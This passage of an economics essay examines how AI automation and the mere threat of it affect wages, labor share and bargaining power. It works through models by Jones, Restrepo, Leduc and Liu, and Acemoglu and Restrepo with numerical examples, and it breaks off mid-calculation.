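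There is less evidence on whole jobs. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the tasks in these benchmarks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a very high score would not mean AI could take over an entire profession. The Remote Labor Index leaves out customer service because it involves talking to clients.

### Why a much better machine might help

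In AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026), the economist Benjamin Jones argues that automation is good for workers as a group only if the machines are vastly better than the workers. If today's AI is mediocre at some tasks, his argument implies that workers should hope it improves.

As machines get better at a task, its output gets cheaper and people spend a smaller share of their income on it. Spending then moves to *bottleneck tasks*, which limit total output because other tasks cannot make up for them. American farms now sell corn for about 10 cents a pound, while a one-pound bag of corn chips costs around $4. Most of the difference pays for trucking, processing, packaging and stocking shelves, which still need many people. Economists use the term *Baumol's cost disease* for this tendency of spending to concentrate on the work that machines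 have improved least.

Farming is also Jones's main historical case. In the eighteenth century it employed 80 to 90 percent of American workers, and today it employs less than 2 percent. Yet real income per worker is about 25 times higher. Labor still receives roughly two thirds of national income, and makers of farm machinery receive only a tiny part.

The small model can't reproduce this, because producers in it spend the same amount on a task whatever it costs. Suppose instead that tasks are complements, so that when machine work gets 1 percent cheaper relative to human work, producers use only half a percent more of it. (The elasticity of substitution is then one half.) People do half of the tasks and machines do the other half. If a machine's cost is a fraction m of a person's, then

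labor share = 1/(1 + √m)

real wage = 4/(1 + √m)²

where the wage equals 1 when people and machines cost the same.

| Machine's cost | Labor share | Real wage |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the person's | 50% | 1.00 |
| 10% below | 51% | 1.05 |
| 90% below | 76% | 2.3 |
| 99% below | 91% | 3.3 |
| Free | 100% | 4.0 |

Very cheap machines raise both the wage and the labor share here, but barely better ones have almost no effect on either. Even free machines can't raise the wage above 4, because the half of the work that people do limits output.

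The table assumes that machines keep doing the same half of the tasks. If machines that cost 99 percent less than people did 90 percent of the tasks instead, the labor share would be 53 percent rather than 91. Jones's mechanism therefore works only if machines get cheaper at the tasks they already do faster than they spread to new ones. That evidently happened over two centuries of farming. Recent history is less encouraging, because the labor share in the United States has fallen since the late 1980s even though computers have become enormously cheaper.

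Something similar can happen within a single job. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* describes a model by Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb in which a worker's output is the product of the quality of each task, so one botched task spoils the whole. When AI takes over some tasks, the worker has more time for the rest. If AI takes half of them, output rises as long as AI does them at least half as well as the worker did. So in this model, even below-average AI can make a worker more productive. But the model assumes that quality rises in proportion to time, and an agent who gets twice as long for a dispute won't settle it twice as well. Higher productivity can also eliminate jobs where demand is fairly fixed.

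Jones accepts the so-so argument that AI only marginally better than people could leave workers worse off. But Jones thinks such small gains are unlikely, because computers are fast and electricity costs less than wages. This is a good argument about the cost of running AI, but it is weaker for tasks like the refund disputes, where running the AI costs 5 cents and checking its work costs $3.45.

### What happens when AI reaches the bottlenecks

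Jones's optimism also depends on people continuing to do some bottleneck tasks, and Jones expects full automation to be far off. *We Won’t be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) studies what happens if full automation arrives. In its model, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means knowing how to do every kind of valuable work with computers, given enough computing power, and computing power grows without limit.

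Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if, for the economy to keep growing, that work must either expand or become enormously expensive. Energy and food production would be examples. Supplementary work, perhaps including crafts and hospitality, can stay at its present scale while the rest of the economy grows.

Restrepo shows that AI eventually does all the bottleneck work. If one kind of bottleneck work were left to people, it would become ever more valuable as the rest of the economy grew, because the number of people is fixed. Eventually, using computers for it would be worth almost any price. The high wages that protect workers in Jones's account are therefore also a reason to automate their work. *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?* credits the economist Phil Trammell with the same objection.

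In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, total output becomes

Y = A × (Q + c₁H₁ + c₂H₂ + …)

Here Q is the economy's computing power, H₁ is the number of people with the first skill, and c₁ is the computing power it would take to replace one of them. A is the output that one unit of computing power produces. People and computers now add to output separately, whereas before, each made the other more valuable. A person with the first skill earns A × c₁, the value of the computing power their work saves.

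If a worker can do several tasks, the one that takes the most computing power to replicate sets her wage. Suppose an hour of the agent's routine answers costs $2 in computing to replicate, and an hour of settling disputes costs $30. She settles disputes and earns $30 an hour. She stays employed, but her wage stops growing with the economy. Since computing power keeps growing and the number of people doesn't, labor's share of income falls toward zero.

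Yet in this model workers as a group aren't poorer than before AGI. Restrepo imagines sending a small cross-section of the workforce to a zone without AI, where they produce what they did before AGI. In a competitive economy this can't raise total output, so their wages outside the zone must already be at least as high as they would be inside it. The proof fails if people also need something scarce that AI uses too, such as land or energy, because they would then have to outbid data center operators for it. It also covers only workers' total wages, so people whose skills take little computing power to replicate can lose while others gain.

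Further improvement in AI no longer helps workers at that point. If better algorithms halved the computing power needed for every kind of work, each unit of computing would produce twice as much output, but a worker would save half as many units, so the wage would stay the same. If the improvement affected only the agent's kind of work, her wage would fall by nearly half. Jones's advice to hope for a machine that far outperforms people makes sense only while people still have tasks the machine can't do.

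### Is the danger at the start or at the end?

Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) models how wages change as AI automates increasingly complex tasks. Wages rise at first because the economy becomes more productive, then fall as the displacement of workers outweighs that gain.

The long-run outcome for wages depends on whether human work has a maximum complexity. If it does, AI reaches full automation in finite time and wages collapse, however much people save. If complexity has no limit and enough very complex tasks remain, wages can rise forever. Korinek's summary in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) adds that even then, wages may decline if automation moves too quickly. The two main AGI scenarios reach full automation in 20 years and in 5. In another scenario, society reserves some jobs, such as priest and judge, for people,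 and wages keep growing because labor stays scarce.

A collapse in wages seems to conflict with Restrepo's result that total wages end up higher than before, partly because the comparisons differ. Korinek and Suh describe a fall from a peak during the transition, while Restrepo compares wages at the end with wages at the beginning. Restrepo's economy also starts with only labor, so people who left for the zone without AI would not need machines or buildings that AI firms also want.

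In the numerical example in *Organizing Intelligence*, AI that only matches the average person already cuts specialists' pay by 30 percent. All of them keep working, but AI lowers the price of what they make. When AI is better than every person at both of the example's tasks, specialists earn less than a tenth of their original pay. The example measures pay against the cost of running AI, so it leaves out what workers gain from cheaper products. Jones's mechanism has little effect here because AI and people sell the same product.

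Wages are at risk both early and late in AI's improvement, for opposite reasons. Early on, exposed workers lose because AI saves too little, and better or cheaper AI could reverse their losses. Later, they lose because AI can do the last task that only they could do. In between, people who do the remaining bottleneck tasks may be paid better than ever, so a few years of rising wages would be poor evidence that the risk had passed.

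The late fall could also be sudden. Restrepo distinguishes transitions limited by computing power from those limited by algorithms. If computing power is the constraint, firms know how to automate a task long before it is worth doing, and wages move smoothly. Pay for a particular skill can dip for a while as AI takes over one of its tasks, but total wages keep rising. If algorithms are the constraint, firms automate a task as soon as someone finds out how. Wages can then drop at any step where the saving is small, and they always drop when AI learns the last task that a skill is good for. Firms also have the most to gain from automating that last task, because they can't stop paying the worker altogether until then.

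Current AI shows signs of being limited by both computing power and algorithms. When Kelly and colleagues let Google's Gemini 4 Carbon reason for longer, its reliability on mathematical and rule-following questions rose from 55 to 98 percent, so more computing power improves results on that kind of work. On visual questions, its reliability rose only from 67 to 70 percent. AI seems to need better algorithms to improve at work that depends on vision, and the people who do that work may get little warning before those algorithms arrive.

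## Can AI lower pay without replacing anyone?

In the task models, AI changes wages only by doing work. But unused AI, like the shop's $2.40 chatbot, can also lower pay, though economists disagree about how much.

### Dividing the surplus

Many economic models divide the surplus by a rule that the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950. Take an insurance claims handler, with all amounts in thousands of dollars a year. The rule uses four numbers:

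- y is what she produces for the firm, here 100.
- b is her outside option, here 50.
- d is the firm's outside option.
- β is her share of the surplus, here one half.

Together the two sides have y, and apart they would have b + d. The surplus is the difference, y − b − d. Nash's rule gives the worker her outside option plus her share of the surplus:

wage = b + β(y − b − d)

If the firm can get nothing done without her, d is 0. The surplus is then 50, her wage is 75 and the firm keeps 25.

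Nash looked for the agreement that would meet a few reasonable conditions, such as treating two bargainers in identical positions alike. The answer is the wage that makes the product of the two sides' gains as large as possible. At a wage of 75, each side gains 25 compared with parting, and the product is 625. At 70, she would gain 20 and the firm 30, and the product would be only 600. (If the shares are unequal, the worker's gain is raised to the power β and the firm's to the power 1 − β before multiplying.)

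Suppose the firm could buy an AI system that would handle her claims and earn the firm 30 after all costs, including checking and errors. The surplus shrinks to 20, so her wage is 50 plus half the surplus, or 60. The firm keeps her because they are still better off by a combined 20 if she stays. Output stays at 100 and the AI is never used, but the firm now keeps 15 a year that used to go to her. Firms may also choose to automate well-paid jobs, which is a separate effect.

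Every extra dollar that the AI would earn the firm lowers her wage by β dollars, here 50 cents. When d reaches 50, the surplus is gone and her wage equals her outside option. Above 50, no wage suits both sides, and the firm replaces her. She loses all of her pay above her outside option before the firm uses the AI, so this loss would not show up in layoff counts. In practice, employers seldom cut pay outright, so the loss would probably come through smaller raises. If the AI improves quickly, the firm could replace her before her wage has fallen far.

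The AI's quality affects her wage only through d. A system that does her work equally well at a full cost of 70 has the same effect as a much worse one that produces 40 and costs 10.

### When every employer has the same AI

The calculation kept the worker's outside option at 50, but that number depends on what other employers pay. It assumes she would need four months to find a similar job and would then work the other eight months of the year at 75 a year, earning 50.

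Other insurers can buy the same AI, so they also cut their wage to 60. Eight months at 60 comes to only 40, and her wage becomes

40 + 0.5 × (100 − 40 − 30) = 55

Other insurers can now pay 55 too, which lowers her outside option again. Her wage eventually settles at 52.5 and her outside option at 35. She loses 22.5 a year even though nobody uses the AI, which is 50% more than she lost when only her own employer had it.

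Even a handler whose employer can't use AI earns less. If her outside option also falls to 35 while her employer's stays at zero, her wage falls from 75 to 67.5.

Lower wages do protect jobs. If the worker's outside option stayed at 50, the firm would replace her with AI worth 60 to it. If her outside option falls along with wages elsewhere, it settles at 20, her wage settles at 30, and the firm keeps her. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) finds a similar stabilizing effect in a model of firms that compete to automate. In that model, workers who lose their jobs compete for the remaining ones and push wages down until AI saves firms almost nothing. The workers who keep their jobs then earn little more than what AI costs the firm, and spending across the economy collapses because of low pay rather than job losses.

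Unemployment benefits, minimum wages and work that AI can't do would stop the fall earlier. If the handler could always get 45 from other work, her wage would be 57.5.

### Would the firm carry out its threat?

At a wage of 75, the firm earns 25 from the handler's work. If AI would earn it only 20, the firm would lose 5 by replacing her, so it would never do so. Yet under Nash's rule, she accepts a wage of 65 to avoid being replaced.

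Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, criticize economists for putting outside options into the rule this way. They argue that an outside option affects the deal only if the bargainer would otherwise take it. Under this *outside option principle*, AI worth 20 leaves the wage at 75, because the firm already earns 25. If the AI is worth 30, the worker has to give the firm 30 but no more, so her wage falls to 70.

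| What AI would earn the firm | Wage by Nash's rule | Wage by the outside option principle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75 | 75 |
| 20 | 65 | 75 |
| 30 | 60 | 70 |
| 40 | 55 | 60 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 |

The two predictions also differ for the support agent on $23 an hour. Her shop earned $7 an hour from her work and would have earned $6 from the chatbot it left switched off. Under the outside option principle, her wage stays at $23, but under Nash's rule it drops to $20.50 if she keeps the same share of the surplus.

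*Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) sets out the model of haggling behind this principle. Two sides take turns making offers, which the other can accept or counter, and both lose from delay. If both are rational and know each other's position, they agree at once, because each can work out what the other would hold out for. The split depends on how patient each side is. When offers follow each other quickly, two equally patient sides get half each, while a worker who is twice as impatient as the firm gets a third. In this model, β reflects the worker's patience relative to the firm's, which suggests that people without savings are in a weak bargaining position because they can't wait as long.

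Now suppose either side can walk away after refusing an offer. If the firm would get less by leaving than by continuing to bargain, it won't leave. The worker knows this, so she can ignore a threat to leave.

The same reasoning applies to her own threats. A next-best job worth 50 doesn't help someone who already earns 75. The right-hand column can start at 75 only if her 50 is income she would have during the dispute, perhaps from casual work.

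Whether AI would earn the firm money during a dispute or only after one therefore matters a great deal. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, showed that haggling leads to Nash's rule if b and d are the right quantities. If people settle to avoid further delay, b and d are what each side has while they argue, but if they settle because talks might break down for good, b and d are what each side would have after a breakdown.

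A welding robot takes months to install, so it can't help a factory during a dispute. Its effect on pay should be closer to what the right-hand column shows. But a firm can rent AI by the hour, start it the day the handler stops work and cancel it when she returns. In that case Nash's rule applies, and even AI worth 20 lowers her wage. The objection is therefore weaker for software than for machinery, and weaker still in a strike.

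But most people keep working while they negotiate a raise, so the firm rarely has a gap to fill. It may instead fear that a worker will get fed up and quit. If that risk exists whatever the two sides intend, AI lowers her wage, again by Nash's rule, because the firm would lose less if she left.

The principle also depends on who can leave and when. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein assume that a bargainer has to hear an offer before leaving, which always gives the other side a last chance to save the deal. They cite Avner Shaked's work on markets where people can leave as soon as the other side refuses their offer. That model has several possible outcomes, and in some of them an employer can credibly threaten to automate the work if a worker refuses its offer.

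In Binmore, Shaked and Sutton's experiment, the principle predicted the deals well compared with the conventional use of Nash's rule, but the subjects knew what their alternatives were worth. A claims handler can only guess what AI would earn her employer, and a manager who has just watched a sales demonstration might overestimate it. So a threat to replace her with AI could work even though she would dismiss it if both sides knew the facts.

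### Do real wages follow outside options?

Four large reforms to Austria's unemployment benefits improved some workers' outside option and left others' unchanged. Jäger, Schoefer and colleagues (2018), in *Wages and the Value of Nonemployment*, used the reforms to test whether wages respond. Nash's rule predicts that an extra dollar of benefits raises wages by 24 to 48 cents. Wages actually rose by less than 1 cent per extra dollar, and the researchers could rule out a rise of more than 3 cents.

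Wages hardly moved even for low-paid people who could expect long unemployment and so should have cared most about benefits. They also hardly moved for people who had recently been unemployed or had just changed jobs. This matters because people starting a job have just agreed on a wage, while a long-serving employee's pay might not have come up for negotiation.

How this applies to AI depends on why wages did not respond to unemployment benefits. One possible explanation, based on the outside option principle, is that unemployment is so much worse than a job that workers gain nothing by threatening to choose it. By the same reasoning, a firm would gain nothing by threatening to replace a worker with AI that would earn it less than the worker does.

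Workers may instead compare their job with other jobs and hardly think about unemployment. AI could still reduce their pay by reducing what other employers offer, as in the example of the insurers. Or employers may set pay by fixed scales without bargaining over it individually. A new AI system would then have no effect on pay until somebody revised the scales, and then it could affect everyone on them.

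Nash's rule itself could survive if β were close to 1. The rule can be rewritten as

wage = (1 − β)b + β(y − d)

so a worker who gets nearly the whole surplus has a wage that barely depends on b. But her wage would then fall almost dollar for dollar as d rose, which would make AI more dangerous to her. This is hard to believe as a general explanation, because employers would earn almost nothing from the people they hire.

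The reforms changed workers' alternatives but not firms', so they don't directly test the effect of AI. But they show that the most common version of the bargaining formula fails badly for workers' alternatives, the side researchers can test. The wage cut of 15 in the example is therefore better treated as an upper limit on the cut one firm's unused AI could cause than as a forecast.

### An economy in which firms can automate vacancies

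Leduc and Liu (*American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics*, 2024) estimate how the threat of automation affects a whole economy. In their quarterly model, firms can automate jobs they have failed to fill.

At the start of each quarter, a firm with an unfilled vacancy learns what it would cost to automate the job, an amount that varies randomly between firms and over time. If the cost is low enough, the firm installs a machine and withdraws the vacancy. Otherwise it advertises the job. If it finds a suitable worker, they bargain over the wage by Nash's rule. If not, it keeps the vacancy and gets another chance to automate it the next quarter.

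So a firm that fails to agree with an applicant still has a vacancy, and d is the value of that vacancy. In the standard model of job search, an open vacancy is worth nothing, because firms keep creating them until another would bring no profit. In Leduc and Liu's model, vacancies are costly to create, so existing ones have value, and the chance to automate them adds to that value. If the claims handler's employer had a one-in-three chance of using AI worth 30, and would otherwise get nothing, d would be 10 and her wage would be 70.

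The threat has its largest effect when business is good. Workers can normally get raises in a boom because their work is worth more and other employers are hiring. But a boom also makes the AI's work worth more. Suppose the AI does everything that the handler does at a full cost of 70, and a boom raises the value of the work from 100 to 110. If d stayed at 30, her wage would rise from 60 to 65. But the AI would now earn the firm 40, which raises d to 40. The surplus is still 20, so her wage stays at 60 and the firm gets the entire gain. In Leduc and Liu's model, wages rise in a typical boom, partly because jobs become easier to find, but they rise by less than they would without the threat.

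The threat of automation also leads firms to open more vacancies, because a vacancy is less risky to open if the firm can automate the job when nobody suitable applies. Machines fill some of these vacancies and people fill the rest. In theory, overall employment could rise or fall, but it rises under Leduc and Liu's estimates. More hiring also restores some of the workers' leverage. If the claims handler needed three months instead of four to find another job, AI worth 30 at every insurer would leave her with a wage of 56 instead of 52.5.

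Firms in this model automate only unfilled positions, so nobody loses an existing job to a machine. In an earlier draft, *Robots or Workers?* (2020), Leduc and Liu also tried a version in which firms automate filled jobs, but it fit American data much worse. Unemployment and vacancies rose and fell together in that version, whereas in reality vacancies are usually scarce when unemployment is high. Automating unfilled positions also resembles the hiring freezes in Gartner's survey.

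Leduc and Liu fitted the model to quarterly American data on unemployment, vacancies, wages and productivity, starting in 1985. They wanted to explain why the number of vacancies per unemployed person swings so much more than wages do. In their 2020 draft, this ratio was about 40 times as volatile as wages, both in the data and in the model, but only about 9 times as volatile when they removed the threat from the model. Removing the threat therefore cut relative volatility by more than three quarters in that draft, but by only 36 percent in the February 2023 version. That is still a large effect, but the size of the revision shows how much the answer depends on the details of the model.

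*Are Workers Losing to Robots?* (2019), an *Economic Letter* from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, estimates how much automation reduced the labor share, which fell from about 63 percent in 2000 to 56 percent in 2018. In its model, the share would have fallen only to about 59.5 percent if automation had stayed at its long-run average, so automation explains half of the fall. In that case, productivity would have grown even more slowly, and wages would have grown faster. The estimate combines the effect of machines taking over work with the effect of the threat of automation on bargaining, so the threat alone explains less than half of the fall. The estimate also comes from an early version of the model.

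The larger problem is that Leduc and Liu assume Nash's rule, under which every improvement in the firm's alternative directly lowers wages. If the outside option principle is right, many of those improvements would not affect wages. The model can show how strong the threat would have to be to explain the data, but wages might also be steady because most firms review pay only once a year.

Leduc and Liu also ran a test that doesn't rely on the full model, comparing 15 American industries from 2001 to 2019. They used consultants' scores for how much of each industry's work could be automated. When computers got cheaper, vacancies rose more and unemployment fell more in the industries with high scores. This supports the prediction that the option to automate encourages firms to create jobs, but it doesn't test the prediction about wages.

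### Looking for the threat in pay data

The effect of unused technology on pay is difficult to study. Comparing firms that bought robots with firms that didn't would miss it, because both groups could have threatened to buy them. Researchers have instead compared whole occupations or regions.

*Automation Threat and Wage Bargaining* (Arnoud, 2019) compared occupations in the Current Population Survey, a survey of American households. It measured the threat of automation with an index of how easily machines could do each occupation. Where the threat was greater, wages were lower and rose less with experience. Leduc and Liu describe an earlier version of the paper, which used the 2013 survey and found that wages also grew more slowly in threatened occupations after allowing for differences between the workers.

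The wage loss was larger where unions were stronger. Nash's rule predicts this, because a worker with a larger share of the surplus loses more when the surplus shrinks. Suppose a union gets the claims handler 80 percent of the surplus. AI worth 30 then cuts her wage from 90 to 66. With only 20 percent, her wage would fall from 60 to 54. She loses four times as much with the larger share, although she still earns more. We would have less reason to expect this pattern if wages in threatened occupations had fallen only because employers needed fewer people.

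Still, Arnoud's evidence is indirect. The index, which Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne developed, started from subjective judgments about which occupations machines could take over completely. It doesn't measure which firms had already automated, so some of the wage loss might come from machines in use. Low pay growth in routine occupations could also have other causes, such as competition from imports. Arnoud had planned to use British records that link workers to their employers, according to the project's grant description, Equitable Growth's *Automation threat and wage bargaining* (2018). Such records would have made it easier to separate the effect of the threat from that of actual automation.

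*Automation Threat and Labor Market Power* (Byambasuren, 2025) comes closer to measuring bargaining power. It estimates the *markdown* in German manufacturing from 1997 to 2018, which is the extra revenue one more worker brings in, divided by the wage. A markdown of 1 means workers receive all of that revenue. At the average markdown of 1.27, workers received about 79 cents of each extra euro they brought in, compared with 89 cents at the median plant.

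Wages can fall because workers lost leverage or because they became less productive. The markdown, which is the proportional gap between the value workers add and their pay, helps distinguish the two. It stays the same when wages fall in step with productivity, but rises when employers lower pay by threatening to replace workers.

Byambasuren measured the threat of automation by each district's exposure to industrial robots in the car industry. Only about 7 percent of manufacturing plants had any robots in 2018, so in most places robots were mainly a possibility. Because local conditions might have affected both wages and German plants' robot purchases, Byambasuren predicted each district's exposure from robot purchases in six other European countries and the district's mix of industries ten years earlier.

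Across all workers, the threat had no measurable effect. One more robot per thousand workers raised the markdown by 0.0001, with a standard error of 0.0035. Even at the top of the 95 percent confidence interval, workers' 79 cents would fall by less than half a cent.

An effect appeared only in smaller groups. In eastern Germany, exposure to robots raised the markdown for people in routine work, especially in districts with low union coverage. Byambasuren suggests that these workers had few alternatives, because the east has fewer and smaller employers and people there are reluctant to move. Most large carmakers are in the west, so workers in the east may have faced the threat of robots more than actual robots.

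This result is fragile. It is highly significant by the usual calculation, but not after correcting for the tendency of districts with similar industries to have similar errors. Data from other countries also predict exposure less well in the eastern districts with low union coverage. And a researcher who divides workers by region, type of work and union coverage will sometimes find an effect in one group by chance.

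The pattern is also hard to reconcile with Arnoud's. If unions only increased workers' share of the surplus, the markdown should have risen most where unions were strong, but it rose where they were weak. This may be because strong unions also make it harder for firms to replace people, which keeps d low. *Automation and occupational wage trends*, an OECD working paper, similarly finds that falling union coverage is associated with weaker relative wage growth in occupations that machines could take over.

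The near-zero average result is less reassuring about AI than it looks. If the outside option principle holds, a robot that most plants would lose money on shouldn't affect pay at those plants. But a chatbot subscription can be a realistic alternative for a much larger share of employers, and they don't need a factory to try it.

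## Why would firms automate when the gain is small?

The insurance claims handler earns 75 and could earn 50 elsewhere, again in thousands of dollars a year. Suppose an AI system could do her work equally well at a full cost of 70. If she and the firm can renegotiate, she takes a pay cut and keeps her job. But if they can't, because a union contract sets her pay or the firm has one pay scale for everyone in her grade, the firm replaces her and saves 5. She moves to the job that pays 50 and loses 25.

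The firm spends 70 on a machine to replace a worker who then produces only 50 in her new job, so society loses 20, assuming the new job pays what her work there is worth. The firm buys the machine because it compares the machine's cost with her wage, while the cost to society of keeping her is only what she could produce elsewhere.

If the system cost 40, the firm would save 35, which is more than the worker would lose, and society would gain 10. The firm would gain while society lost only if the system cost between 50 and 75. So-so automation falls in that range whenever the worker earns a rent. Even a barely better system adds a little to output in the competitive models, where nobody earns a rent, but it can reduce output when workers do earn rents.

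### Why well-paid work attracts machines

In their 2026 *Quarterly Journal of Economics* paper on rent dissipation, Acemoglu and Restrepo build this gap into a model of the whole economy. Each job's rent is a fixed markup, and firms hire until the last worker brings in just what she costs. So the last worker hired in a job that pays 75 adds 75 to output, while an equally skilled worker in a job that pays 50 adds 50. Moving someone from the second job to the first would raise output by 25, but no firm wants another worker at 75. There are therefore too few well-paid jobs even before firms automate.

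Now suppose a new machine can do either job for 70. Firms will automate the job that pays 75 and leave the other alone. Acemoglu and Restrepo prove that this happens even if inventors don't target well-paid tasks. If the tasks that machines could do pay the same mix of rents as all other tasks, the ones firms automate will still pay higher rents. The workers then move to jobs where they produce less, and their rents disappear. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this rent dissipation.

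High pay for dangerous or unpleasant work attracts machines too, but automating that work isn't wasteful, because the worker is also spared the danger.

The waste depends on pay being rigid. Under Nash's rule, the claims handler's wage would drop to 60 and the firm would keep her. She would lose some of her rent to the firm, but output would stay the same. If her pay can't fall and the firm automates her job, she loses all of her rent, most of it goes to no one, and output falls. Rent dissipation and the bargaining threat are therefore partly alternatives. Acemoglu and Restrepo's result requires only partial rigidity, which seems realistic because employers rarely cut pay.

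### How to measure a rent

Nobody can observe a rent directly, because it depends on the pay in a job the worker didn't take. Acemoglu and Restrepo infer it from American data for 1980 to 2016, dividing workers into 500 groups by education, sex, age, ethnicity and place of birth. They estimate the share of its tasks that each group lost to automation, using the decline in labor shares in 49 industries that robots, software and specialized machinery can explain, and assuming that firms automated only routine tasks. With controls for education, sex and industry trends, the average wage of a group that lost 10 percentage points more of its tasks fell by about 20 percent relative to other groups.

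The study estimates how much of that fall was lost rent by comparing wages within each group. The lowest-paid members presumably earn no rent, so their wages should fall only because demand for the group dropped. Members with good jobs for people of their background should also lose rent, so their wages should fall more. For every 10 points of lost tasks, wages in the lower part of a group fell by about 16 percent, while those between the 70th and 90th percentiles fell by 25 to 30 percent. At the very top, wages fell about as little as at the bottom, perhaps because machines couldn't do some of the best-paid tasks.

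They also check directly whether exposed groups moved out of jobs that seem to pay rents. Two signs of a rent are that people take a large pay cut when they lose the job and find another, and that they seldom quit. The quit rate helps separate rents from extra pay for unpleasant work, since people have no special reason to stay in a job that pays more only because it is worse.

| Measure | Pay in automated jobs above workers' alternatives |
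|---|---|
| Extra wage losses among a group's better-paid members | 37% |
| Pay differences between industries and occupations | 39% |
| Pay cuts after losing a job | 20% |
| Moves straight to another job | 28% |
| Voluntary quits into unemployment | 45% |

The lowest figure deserves more weight because it comes from comparing the same people's pay before and after they lost a job. Pay differences between industries could partly reflect abilities that the census doesn't record. But the measure based on pay cuts distinguishes only six broad types of occupation, so it misses moves from good to bad jobs within a type. Acemoglu and Restrepo settle on 35 percent.

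### What the lost rents cost

On that figure, automation accounts for 52 percent of the rise in wage inequality between the groups. Lost rents make up 10 of the 52 points, or about a fifth of automation's contribution. Without lost rents, automation would have raised the average real wage by about 4.5 percent over the whole period. With them, the gain is only 0.5 percent. For men without a college degree, lost rents turn an estimated fall of 2.4 percent into one of 8 percent. (Their wages actually fell by 6.5 percent.)

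Acemoglu and Restrepo find that lost rents offset 60 to 90 percent of the productivity gains from automation. To see why in a simplified version of the formula, suppose some workers could earn $100 elsewhere and receive a rent of 35 percent, so the firm pays them $135. Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that automation cuts the cost of a task by 30 percent, so the firm saves $40.50. The workers lose their $35 rent, which cancels 86 percent of the saving and leaves a net gain of $5.50. The full calculation, which also accounts for how displaced workers compete with others, gives 90 percent.

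| Rent | Firm saves | Workers lose | Share of saving lost | Full estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $36 | $20 | 56% | 60% |
| 35% | $40.50 | $35 | 86% | 90% |
| 50% | $45 | $50 | 111% | over 100% |

So the figures of 60 and 90 each depend on an assumed rent, and a third plausible value makes automation reduce productivity. The statistical uncertainty is even wider, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 12 to 59 percent around the 35 percent estimate. Under the simplified formula, lost rents could therefore cancel anywhere from a third of the saving to more than all of it.

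The assumed cost saving of 30 percent matters just as much. With a rent of 35 percent, automation has to cut costs by about 26 percent before society gains anything, so the assumed saving is only just enough. The 30 percent figure comes from studies of industrial robots, and Acemoglu and Restrepo apply it to software and other machinery for lack of better data. If automation instead cut costs by 70 percent, as in Restrepo's own example of European robots, lost rents would cancel only about a third of the gain. The evidence that automation pushed people out of well-paid jobs is therefore much stronger than the evidence that this displacement wiped out most of the productivity gain.

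### Would AI destroy rents in the same way?

Firms have the same reason to automate well-paid work first whatever the technology. *Study*, an MIT News article about the paper (Dizikes, 2026), gives the example of call-center technology, which a manager may install even if it makes the business less productive, as long as it lowers the wage bill enough. "You can reduce costs while reducing productivity," Acemoglu says in the article.

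The effect could be much larger or smaller, though, because the estimates cover routine work before 2016. Acemoglu and Restrepo find some signs that rent dissipation weakened over time, which would make sense if firms automated the tasks with the highest rents first. AI can do work that earlier machines couldn't, including work in licensed professions whose rents are still intact. But the licensing rules that create those rents may forbid firms to automate the work.

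The cost of AI matters more than either of these. The same workers cost $135 and could earn $100 elsewhere. If AI did their work for a twentieth of the price, roughly like the chatbot that answers routine questions, the firm would save $128 and the workers would lose $35, so the lost rents would offset only a modest part of a large gain. If AI were only 13 percent cheaper than the workers, the firm would save about $18 and they would still lose $35, leaving society about $17 worse off.

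### When one more worker raises everyone's pay

Firms can also have a reason to automate low-paid work. *Monopsony power* is a firm's ability to pay less without losing many workers, and a firm that has it usually has to raise pay to hire more people.

Suppose a warehouse employs ten people at $20 an hour. To attract an eleventh, it has to offer $21, and it can't pay the others less for the same work. The eleventh worker therefore costs $31 an hour, which is her own $21 plus a $1 raise for each of the other ten. A machine that does her work for $25 an hour saves the warehouse $6, even though it costs more than her wage. The ten colleagues miss out on $10 in raises between them, so society is $4 worse off than if the warehouse had hired her.

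*Monopsony and Automation* (Azar, Chugunova and colleagues, 2023) adds this incentive to a task model. An employer in a competitive labor market compares the machine's cost with the wage, w. An employer with monopsony power compares it with w × (1 + 1/θ), where θ is the percentage by which its workforce grows when it raises pay by 1 percent. If θ is 4, each additional worker costs the firm 25 percent more than her wage, so it will buy machines that cost up to 25 percent more than the wages of the workers they replace.

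If a new machine is barely worth having, only firms with monopsony power may want it. But a machine doesn't necessarily do more damage where employers have more power, because job losses can be larger in competitive markets when it is so cheap that every firm adopts it.

To see which case is more common, Azar and colleagues compare 722 American commuting zones, areas where most people both live and work. They predict each zone's exposure to robots from its mix of industries and the spread of robots in five European countries. One more robot per thousand workers lowered employment by about 2 percent on average between 1990 and 2015. The effect on employment was about 60 percent larger in a zone at the 75th percentile of employer concentration than in one at the 25th. The effect on hourly wages, which they measure up to 2007, was about 35 percent larger. Many of the additional people without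 jobs in concentrated zones had stopped looking for work, so they weren't counted as unemployed.

This fits the theory but doesn't show that monopsony power caused more automation. Azar and colleagues have no data on how many robots firms in each zone bought. The same number of robots could also hurt workers more in a town with few employers because people who lose their jobs there have few other places to work.

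Under this theory, a minimum wage can discourage automation. If the law requires the warehouse to pay everyone $21, the eleventh worker costs only $21, and the $25 machine is no longer worth buying. In the model of rent dissipation, however, a wage floor that lifts pay above workers' alternatives encourages automation. Which effect is larger depends on whether employers were holding wages down before the minimum wage.

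### When laid-off workers stop buying

*The AI Layoff Trap* (March 2026) describes a gap between private and collective gains that doesn't depend on rents or monopsony power. Workers are also customers, so layoffs reduce sales. A firm that lays people off keeps the whole saving but bears only a small part of the lost sales.

Suppose ten identical firms pay $100 for a task that AI can do for $70. Workers spend half their income on the industry's products, and people who lose their jobs replace 30 percent of their lost pay through new work or benefits. Each automated task then costs the industry

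0.5 × 0.7 × $100 = $35

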